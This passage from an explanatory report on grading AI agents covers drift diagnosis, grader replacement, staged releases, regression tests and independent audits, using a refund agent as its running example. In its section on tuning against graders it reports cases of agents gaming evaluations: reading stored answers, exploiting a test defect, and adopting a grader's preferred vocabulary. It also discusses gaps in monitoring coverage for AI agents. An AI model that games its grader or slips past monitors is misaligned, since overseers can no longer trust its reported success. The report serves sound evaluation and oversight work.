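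If no correction is defensible, the company can still publish the 88.5% as the share of runs that the grader passed. It shouldn't call that number a success rate or use it to claim that one agent is better than another. Fiedler similarly recommends that, when a grader is weak, evaluators weaken the claim instead of searching for an estimator that supports it.

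## Keeping grades comparable as agents, graders and traffic change

Suppose the refund dashboard has shown about 88.5% for months and then drops to 82%. If the grader's error rates haven't changed, the agent's true success rate has fallen from 90% to 80%. But other changes could produce the same drop, and rolling back the agent won't necessarily help. Each row of this table would give 82% on its own:

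| What changed | Pass rate on old runs, graded again | Case mix | Tools and systems | Success rate in fresh human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader became stricter, and its sensitivity fell from 0.95 to 0.88 | Falls by 6.5 points | Same | Normal | 90% |
| Disputed damage claims rose from 20% to 60% of cases | Same | Different | Normal | 80% |
| The payment tool fails on one in nine runs that would have succeeded | Same | Same | More errors | 80% |
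| The agent makes more mistakes | Same | Same | Normal | 80% |
| The agent words good replies in a new way that the grader rejects | Same | Same | Normal | 90% |

### Finding the cause of a drop

The company should start with the cheapest check, regrading a fixed set of old runs. It can use the 400 labeled runs from its last calibration, with the policy and ledger records saved at the time. These runs can't change, so if their pass rate changes, the grader has changed. At the prices assumed earlier, the check costs about $1.40.

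If a stricter grader explains the whole drop, it will pass about 328 of the 400 runs instead of 354. Some verdicts will also change by chance. Ghafouri's graders changed their verdict on 6.6% of repeated runs, or about 26 in 400, but these changes go in both directions and mostly cancel. A net loss of more than about 10 passes is therefore unlikely to be chance.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a continuous version of this check on simulated streams of 1,200 AI-written answers. The grader regularly rescored "anchors", which are old answers with fixed human ratings. In one test, a newer Gemini model silently replaced the grader. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five new answers, the method identified the grader as the cause in all 60 simulations. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 answers, it detected the change in only 4. Sparse anchors can also lead the method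 to identify the wrong cause. When Li made the grader much harsher, the ordinary scores often triggered an alarm before the anchors did, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 simulations.

A stable result on old runs shows that the grader hasn't changed, but the grader may still be less accurate on the agent's new runs, as in the last row of the table.

Next, the company should compare the mix of cases. Suppose the agent succeeds on 95% of ordinary refunds and 70% of disputed damage claims, so the grader passes 91.75% of the refunds and 75.5% of the claims. If disputed claims rise from 20% to 60% of traffic, the overall pass rate falls from 88.5% to 82%, although neither group's rate has changed. Weighting the current group rates by the old shares gives 0.8 × 91.75% + 0.2 × 75.5%, or 88.5% again, so the change in mix accounts for the entire drop. Customers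 are getting worse results on average, but an older version of the agent would do no better.

The third check is the environment: tool errors, timeouts, permissions and recent changes to the payment system. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and changed only the computing resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with unlimited resources than with strict limits. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it let the agent use methods that needed more memory, which made the test easier.

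If none of these checks explains the drop, people should label a fresh random sample. With 400 labels, the company might find a success rate of 80% ± 3.9 points, compared with 90% ± 2.9 in the old sample. The difference is 10 ± 4.9 points, so the success rate really did fall. If the rate is still about 90%, the grader is probably rejecting good work of a kind that wasn't in the old runs.

It makes sense to blame the agent only at that point. The company can test directly whether the agent is at fault by running the old and new versions on the same requests in a test system. If the old version succeeds where the new one fails, something that changed between them caused the failure.

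Several causes can also overlap. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent in March and April 2026: a lower default level of reasoning, a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and a prompt that limited the length of replies. They affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Neither internal use nor Anthropic's tests reproduced the problems at first. Recording the date of every change and the share of traffic affected would help the company find such causes faster.

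### Replacing a grader

Changing a grader's model, prompt or software makes it a new grader, so each verdict should be stored with the version that produced it. The refund company should also record when each version went into use and its measured error rates. The rubric needs its own version number, because a new refund policy can make a previously correct run wrong even if the grader's accuracy hasn't changed.

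Pinning a hosted model to a dated version prevents some surprises, but suppliers withdraw old versions. One model became unavailable partway through *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, and an upgrade to another moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. Rescoring 20 fixed essays caught four of the study's five shifts, so even a small set can help detect large changes.

Newer graders aren't always stricter or better. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient than the old one. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a specific explanation for each, so someone reading only the explanations would have missed the failure.

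Zhang and Yang suggest a different response to each of three problems. They developed these for numeric scores, but a pass/fail grader can have similar ones:

| Change in the scores | Pass/fail equivalent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| All move up or down, with the order intact | The grader becomes stricter or more lenient on borderline runs | Measure its error rates and correct for them |
| The order changes | Different runs pass, perhaps at the same overall rate | Regrade the old runs needed for comparison |
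| Nearly all are identical | The grader passes or rejects almost everything | Don't deploy it |

The proposed check uses 48 proposals and about 200 grading calls. When the grader was upgraded from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the check gave a sensible diagnosis but understated the size of the change. The two versions disagreed on whether to pass 12.5% of the 48 proposals, compared with 33% of a larger set. The refund company should therefore try a new grader on random live runs as well as its fixed set.

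The company could have both graders score the same 5,000 runs a day for a week, at about $17.50 a day for the additional grader. If the new grader has a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.80, it would show 89.3% where the old one shows 88.5%. Without the overlap, the company might mistake the 0.8-point difference for an improvement in the agent. The chart should show both lines for the shared week and mark the change of grader, instead of joining the lines into one.

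METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, did something similar when it changed its test tasks and software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives both the old and new estimates for each model it retested. The estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. METR also ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software, and found that the software explained relatively little of the change. It retested only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

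### Alerts when people check every day

With 100,000 verdicts a day, chance moves the dashboard by only about 0.2 points, so an alarm for any statistically significant change would go off constantly as the case mix varied. The company should instead set the alarm for a drop large enough to act on, such as two points on the dashboard, which corresponds to about three points in the true success rate.

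Human labels are scarcer, and testing them repeatedly increases the chance of a false alarm. If the company compares each week's 400 labels with the old success rate at a 5% significance level, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). Checking after every new label would be worse. In Li's simulations, a standard test repeated this way raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

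Li's solution works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. For the refund agent, the company could start with a score of 1, multiply it by 2 for every labeled failure, and multiply it by 8/9 for every good run. If the success rate is still 90%, the expected multiplier is:

0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 8/9 = 1

The score therefore does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often someone checks it. If the success rate has fallen to 80%, the score typically grows by about 4.5% per label and reaches 20 after about 70 labels.

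A long stable period would shrink the score almost to zero and delay a later alarm, so the company should reset the score every week. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% over 52 weeks, the company needs a threshold of 1,040 (20 × 52). A fall to 80% would then take about 160 labels to detect, or just under three days of reviews. Li's own method adjusts the size of the bets as data arrive and tests for changes in both directions.

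### Releasing a new version to a few customers

A staged release sends a small, random share of traffic to the new agent while the old one handles the rest. Both versions face the same mix of cases and the same payment system on the same day, so neither factor can explain a difference in their results. A staged release also limits the damage if the new version is worse. At 100,000 cases a day, a drop in the success rate from 90% to 80% causes 500 extra failures a day if the new version gets 5% of traffic, instead of 10,000 if it gets all of it.

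With 5,000 cases on the new version and 95,000 on the old, the difference between their pass rates has a margin of about ±0.9 points after one day. That is enough to detect a bad general decline but not a fault that affects few customers. If a bug halves the success rate on 2% of cases, the pass rate falls by about 0.6 points, which is detectable after a week, when the margin is ±0.3 points. The company should also compare groups such as long conversations separately, since the bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour.

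A release gate might require that the new version pass the permanent tests, skip no identity or eligibility checks, and stay within one point of the old pass rate for a week. People should also label runs from both versions, because the model grader may miss more of the new version's failures. If a program finds a refund issued without an identity check, a favorable verdict from the model grader shouldn't override that finding.

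Anthropic tested its shorter-reply prompt for several weeks and found no regression. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the prompt. Anthropic now plans to run broad tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might reduce quality, it will also use gradual releases and waiting periods.

### Turning a failure into a permanent test

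Suppose reviewers confirm that the agent sent a refund to a stranger's card, which someone had added during the conversation. The company can turn that case into a permanent test:

1. Save the order, account, policy and customer's messages as they stood before the run, and replace personal details with invented ones.
2. Write down every acceptable result, such as a refund to the original card or a handover to an employee.
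3. Confirm that the faulty agent fails the test and that a correct solution passes.
4. Add a similar case in which the customer has a legitimate new card, so that an agent can't pass by refusing every change.
5. Fix the agent and run both tests before each later release.

Anthropic recommends starting with 20–50 tasks drawn from real failures. When it tested whether Claude searched the web when necessary, it learned to include cases where a behavior should not occur as well as cases where it should. Without questions that Claude should answer from its own knowledge, Claude could have scored well by always searching.

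These tests form a regression suite, which checks that the agent can still do what it did before. Its pass rate should be close to 100%, but requiring a perfect score can block good releases. If an agent passes each of 200 tests 99% of the time, independently, it has a 13% chance of passing them all in one run. The company can rerun any failed test several times and compare the results with the old version's.

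A regression suite that every version passes can reveal a decline but not an improvement. If a new agent halves the failure rate on difficult damage claims, its score on that suite stays at 100%. To measure progress, the company needs a separate capability suite of tasks the agent often fails, and must add harder ones as the agent improves. Tasks the agent now passes reliably can move to the regression suite. Anthropic reports that Qodo, a code-review company, was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests missed the model's gains on longer tasks.

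### When the test was wrong

The CORE-Bench case from the start of the report, in which Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%, shows why evaluators need to know what caused a score to change before they interpret it. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the maintainers' account, reports that switching from their own agent software to the less restrictive Claude Code raised the score to 78%, and that correcting the grading raised it to 95%.

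The grading problems affected nine tasks. The maintainers checked Opus 4.5's answers to eight of them by hand and accepted all eight, and they removed the ninth task because its data were no longer online. They hadn't noticed the faults earlier because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was built. Stronger agents began solving the tasks with faulty grading, sometimes in valid ways the maintainers hadn't expected. A fair comparison with other agents would require checking their answers to these tasks by hand too.

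Switching to Claude Code raised the score by 36 points, more than twice as much as the grading corrections did, but Claude Code wasn't better for every model. Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with the maintainers' software. A company that replaces its agent's model should therefore test the new model with more than one set of prompts and tools before rejecting it.

In several METR tasks, according to Anthropic, the instructions asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that stopped at the target failed, while models that ignored it and kept going could pass. A refund test would have the same fault if the policy allowed refunds of up to $100 but the grader accepted only amounts below $100. In its 2026 revision, METR updated 53 tasks and removed 15, generally because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors or opportunities to cheat.

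Faulty tests can also inflate an agent's score. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a software supplier's account of a talk by the Anthropic engineer Marius Buleandra, describes a new model that scored nine points higher than its predecessor on a data-analysis test. The transcripts showed that the new model often capped the number of rows a database returned by adding a LIMIT clause, which happened to avoid a defect in the test software. Much of the gain disappeared after Buleandra fixed the defect. *Adding Typos Made Haiku’s Accuracy Go Up* traces an apparent improvement in coding to a change in answer format. When the questions had more typos, Haiku more often answered in the format the grader could read.

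A large gain deserves the same investigation as a large drop. A good first step is to read the runs whose verdicts changed, since they could all share one cause.

### Tuning an agent against its own grader

Developers use the grader to improve the agent. They may rewrite its prompt until more runs pass, generate several replies and send the one with the highest score, or train the model to earn better grades. Each method favors good work, but it also favors whatever the grader wrongly accepts, so errors that the agent can exploit are a problem. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a constant error does no harm here, because a grader that adds one point to every score still ranks the replies correctly.

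In one of the contract and code review systems described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a program repeatedly rewrote a grader's prompt to bring its ratings closer to reference scores, and eventually replaced the entire rubric with placeholder text. The grader's output became unreadable, so the surrounding software recorded a default score of 3 out of 5 for everything. The average error against the reference scores was 0.92 points with these default scores, instead of 0.96, so the system selected the broken prompt as the best.

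In another case, agents passed 100% of their tests by reading stored answers, although their true success rate was 68%. A third system's pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% after it adopted the grader's preferred vocabulary, but it identified defects no more precisely. One engineer reported these cases, using small test sets and a single family of models, so they show how such failures happen but not how often.

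The choice of grader also affects agents during training. Wang and colleagues trained four copies of a small phone-operating model, each with rewards from a different grader, and tested them all with a program that inspected the phone's state. The copy trained with that program succeeded on 54.6% of the easier tasks. The three trained with model graders succeeded on 39.9–45.4%, and the most accurate of those graders produced the best of the three agents. The first copy had an advantage because the same program trained and tested it, so the gap may overstate the harm from using model graders.

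Optimization doesn't always lead to exploitation. Zhang and Yang revised research proposals over six rounds using a model's feedback and found no moderate or large effect specific to that model. Their test was short, and the model had no memory of earlier rounds. A company that tunes its agent for months gives errors more time to accumulate.

Suppose the refund team finds a prompt that makes the agent end every conversation with a confident list of completed checks, and this lowers the grader's specificity from 0.70 to 0.40. The success rate on the dashboard would rise to 91.5%, and correcting it with the grader's old error rates would give 94.6%, although the true rate is still 90%.

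A second grader can expose this if the developers never use it for tuning. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) optimizes prompts against GPT-5-mini but uses the stronger GPT-5 for most other measurements. It also compares the graders that detect cheating with labels from two people. This design is sensible, but two models from the same developer may share weaknesses. For refunds, the second grader should come from another model family and read the ledger as well as the transcript.

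Before each release, the evaluation team should have a second grader score the same runs as the first, and should keep the second grader's prompt and individual verdicts from the developers. If the first grader's pass rate rises and the second's doesn't, people should label a sample of the runs on which the two disagree. The company can also add trap cases that no honest agent can pass. For example, the answer key might contain an arbitrary refund amount for an order that doesn't exist, so any agent that gives that amount must have read the key.

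The second grader loses its independence if the company keeps rejecting versions of the agent until one passes that grader. This process favors versions that the grader passes by mistake, even if the developers never see its prompt. The evaluation team should therefore record every use of the grader, replace it periodically, and base any claim of improvement on fresh human labels for both the old and new versions of the agent.

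## Independent audit of the evaluation system

If the refund company's evaluation team makes a mistake in sampling, grading or calculation, its own figures may never reveal it, so someone outside the team should check them from time to time. The auditor doesn't have to evaluate the agent again from scratch. This table lists what to check for the refund agent, in order, with an example of a result that should fail the audit:

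| Check | Evidence | Failing result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Run identifiers from the web server, transcript store, grader's log and dashboard | 2% of runs have no record, most of them crashed, and the company doesn't count them as failures |
| Fresh labels | 400 random runs, labeled without sight of earlier verdicts | The auditor finds 84% success where the company reports 89.6% |
| Rerun of the grader | 500 stored transcripts, the saved ledger records and the original grader version | 40 passes become fails, and only 5 fails become passes |
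| Trace of one figure | The verdicts, labels, weights and code behind it | The auditor gets 87.1% instead of 88.5%, and nobody can explain why |
| Exclusions and rubric changes | Dated rules, old and new rubrics, names of approvers | The company removed 3,000 rejected runs after grading them |
| Decisions | Release records, reopened cases, a trial with a version known to be bad | The release gate approves the bad version |

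### Counting the runs

The auditor checks coverage first because the later checks depend on it. A sample from the transcript store, for example, can't include a run that never reached the store. The auditor needs four counts for the same day: runs started, recorded, graded and included in the published rate. The count of runs started should come from a separate system, such as the web server that receives customers' requests.

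The auditor should match individual run identifiers as well as totals. If 500 runs are missing and automatic retries have created 500 duplicate records, the totals will still agree. The auditor should then report the size of each gap and the reason for it. Leaving out 300 test orders is fine if the exclusion rules cover them, but leaving out 300 long conversations because the grader timed out is a problem, since those may be the cases the agent handles worst.

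Suppose the web server lists 100,000 runs and the transcript store has 98,000, all of them graded and reported. The logging software saves a transcript only when the agent finishes, so most of the missing runs are crashes. Error logs and the payment ledger show that 1,800 of the 2,000 crashed without resolving the case and that the other 200 succeeded. If 90% of the recorded runs were good, the success rate over all runs is:

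(0.90 × 98,000 + 200) / 100,000 = 88.4%

The company's 90% is therefore 1.6 points too high, and 1,800 of the day's 11,600 failures never reached a grader. Without the error logs, the auditor could say only that the rate lies between 88.2% (if all the missing runs failed) and 90.2% (if they all succeeded). That range is always as wide as the missing share of runs, and more labels don't narrow it.

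Labeling would probably not have exposed this error. The rate from the auditor's 400 labels has a margin of error of about ±2.9 points and the company's corrected rate has a margin of ±2.3, so a difference of less than about 3.7 points between them could be chance. If the auditor drew the sample from the transcript store, the error would not create any difference between the two rates.

Auditors can also start from the ledger and check that every refund paid with the agent's credentials matches a recorded run. If one doesn't, the agent may have acted through a route that the web server doesn't count, such as a batch job an engineer started by hand.

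### Checking the grades and the calculation

The auditor should draw the fresh sample from the list of runs started. Refund specialists from outside the company should label it, following the same procedure the company used for its own reference labels. If a run crashed and left no transcript, the specialists can still check whether the customer got the refund that was due.

Mixing in 100 runs that the company's reviewers have already labeled helps check those labels. If the auditor's specialists disagree with the reviewers much more often than the reviewers disagree with one another, the reference labels are probably unreliable, and so are all the error rates the company has calculated from them.

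The 400 runs contain too few failures to test the grader's claimed specificity, so the auditor should add reversed decisions and plant faults that the evaluation team hasn't seen.

Rerunning the grader tests whether the stored verdicts came from the grader the company describes. At the prices assumed earlier, 500 reruns cost less than $2. Some verdicts will change by chance, as they do when the company regrades its own old runs, but a net change of more than about 11 verdicts would be suspicious. A company that hasn't kept the grader's prompt or the ledger records from that day fails this check. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, the auditor can only use a newer grader, and any difference could come from that change.

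To check a published figure, the auditor recalculates it from the individual verdicts and then traces some runs by hand. Financial auditors trace reported amounts back to receipts to find invented entries, and trace receipts forward to the reported amounts to find omitted ones. For the refund agent, the auditor can similarly pick runs from the dashboard and look for their transcripts, then pick payments from the ledger and look for them on the dashboard.

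The most useful test of exclusions is to put the excluded runs back and recalculate. The auditor should also check whether the exclusion rule was written before the verdicts it removed. If the rubric has changed, the auditor should repeat the evaluation team's comparison of the old and new versions.

Finally, the auditor should look for a bad result that led to action, such as a delayed release or a batch of reopened cases. A year without one could mean that the agent never got worse, so the auditor should also submit a version known to be bad. The evaluation system for the food-ordering agent described earlier would have failed this test, because its grader's findings could not stop a release.

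### What companies have promised and what rules require

Current promises and rules mostly concern process, such as whether someone monitors an AI system and keeps records. Much less of their content concerns how often the monitor is wrong.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 under an accord with the White House. The auditor and a new internal team are to monitor model safety, according to the official statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that these pledges are voluntary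 and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the pledges covers the accuracy of a company's graders or monitors, so a company could meet every deadline with a monitor that misses half of all incidents.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, comes closer to addressing accuracy. It describes how the company monitors its internal agents for unauthorized behavior, which is a different task from grading refunds but raises the same questions of coverage and error. The monitoring has several layers, from probes that read a model's internal activations to investigating agents and human responders. It now covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. Tests on recorded incidents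 can measure how many known failures a monitor catches, and audits of traffic can turn up failures it missed, but OpenAI carries out both itself.

Coverage figures depend heavily on which traffic they count. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that in March 2026 OpenAI put the unmonitored share of its internal coding agents' traffic at less than 0.1%. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that a later outside review by METR and Redwood Research, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), found that only roughly 75–94% of another class of internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring in July. Both figures could be right because they count different traffic. The refund company should therefore list every way its agent can run, including phone calls, partners' websites and batch jobs, and report coverage for each.

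The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system. It also recommends that organizations evaluate and document how effective their metrics and testing processes are. That covers grader accuracy in principle, but the framework is voluntary and sets no minimum accuracy or sample size.

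Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk AI systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analyzing data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, so that they can check whether the systems still comply with the law. The article sets no accuracy standard for model graders used to produce this data.

The EU has also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the eight categories of use in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2028 to other high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The Annex III categories include employment, education and access to credit, so an online shop's refund agent probably falls outside them.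 The requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026.

A company like the refund company may therefore have no legal duty to measure its grader's errors. If it hires an auditor, it should write the accuracy checks into the contract, because an audit based only on these promises and rules could leave them out.

### Independence, access and privacy

An auditor with no access to the company's systems can check little more than the arithmetic in its published reports. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators of AI companies need the same access as employees, partly because risk depends on a company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every deployment. The argument also applies to refunds, because only the company has the list of runs that were started.

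The company that grants access can also limit it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in December 2026, in which the nonprofit research lab's staff will review OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception and judge how well those tests capture it. Of the current arrangements, this comes closest to an outside audit of grader accuracy. But OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions in the report. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

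Critics consider this kind of access too narrow. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of OpenAI's four groups of assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Interviews matter because employees know about problems that the records don't show, such as the payment tool's misleading "success" messages in the refund example. OpenAI responded that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

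Another of the four, Apollo Research, has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. By early December, Apollo had reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might keep it from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Both groups kept the right to publish the limits of their work, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined. The refund company's auditor should insist on the same right and should mark any check the company blocked as "not verified" rather than "passed". Readers can then distinguish an audit that found no missing runs from one whose auditor never received the web server's list.

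The auditor can also test coverage without relying on that list. The auditor could get senior management's permission to send 150 invented refund requests through the ordinary customer channel without telling the evaluation team, then later ask for the records of those runs. If 2% of such runs go unrecorded, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 150 will be missing (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰).

Delays before publication are harder to judge. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants assessors to allow time for fixes before they publish their findings. This is sensible for a security flaw that others could exploit. An inflated success rate creates no such danger, so a refund company has less reason to delay publishing the audit.

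Money can also compromise an auditor. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce, but it covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. A commercial auditor has to charge, but the board, rather than the team under audit, can hire the auditor and agree on a fee that doesn't depend on the result. Public bodies aren't automatically independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US Commerce Department's AI center were asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

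Double labeling 400 runs takes 67 hours and accounts for most of the cost of the refund audit. Labeling only 100 would take 17 hours, but the margin of error would be ±5.9 points, so the audit would catch only a large misstatement. A company on a tight budget could repeat the counts and the rerun every quarter and pay for fresh labels once a year, or after a major change to the agent.

Customers' privacy limits what an auditor should see. The coverage check needs only run identifiers, times and status codes, so the auditor can do it without reading conversations, but labeling requires the text. In the system OpenAI described in March, people saw only the sessions that the monitor had flagged, which the company said helped limit human review. But flagged sessions, like rejected refunds, leave out whatever the monitor missed. The auditor's random sample exposes only 400 customers' conversations,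 which seems reasonable for an estimate of those misses.

The company can reduce the exposure further by letting the specialists read the sample on its own premises, with names and addresses removed. Blacking out every card number would hide a refund to a stranger's card. If software instead replaces each card number with its own code throughout the sample, a specialist can see that the customer paid with card A and the refund went to card B. The company should also schedule the auditor's rerun of the grader before retention limits require it to delete the transcripts.
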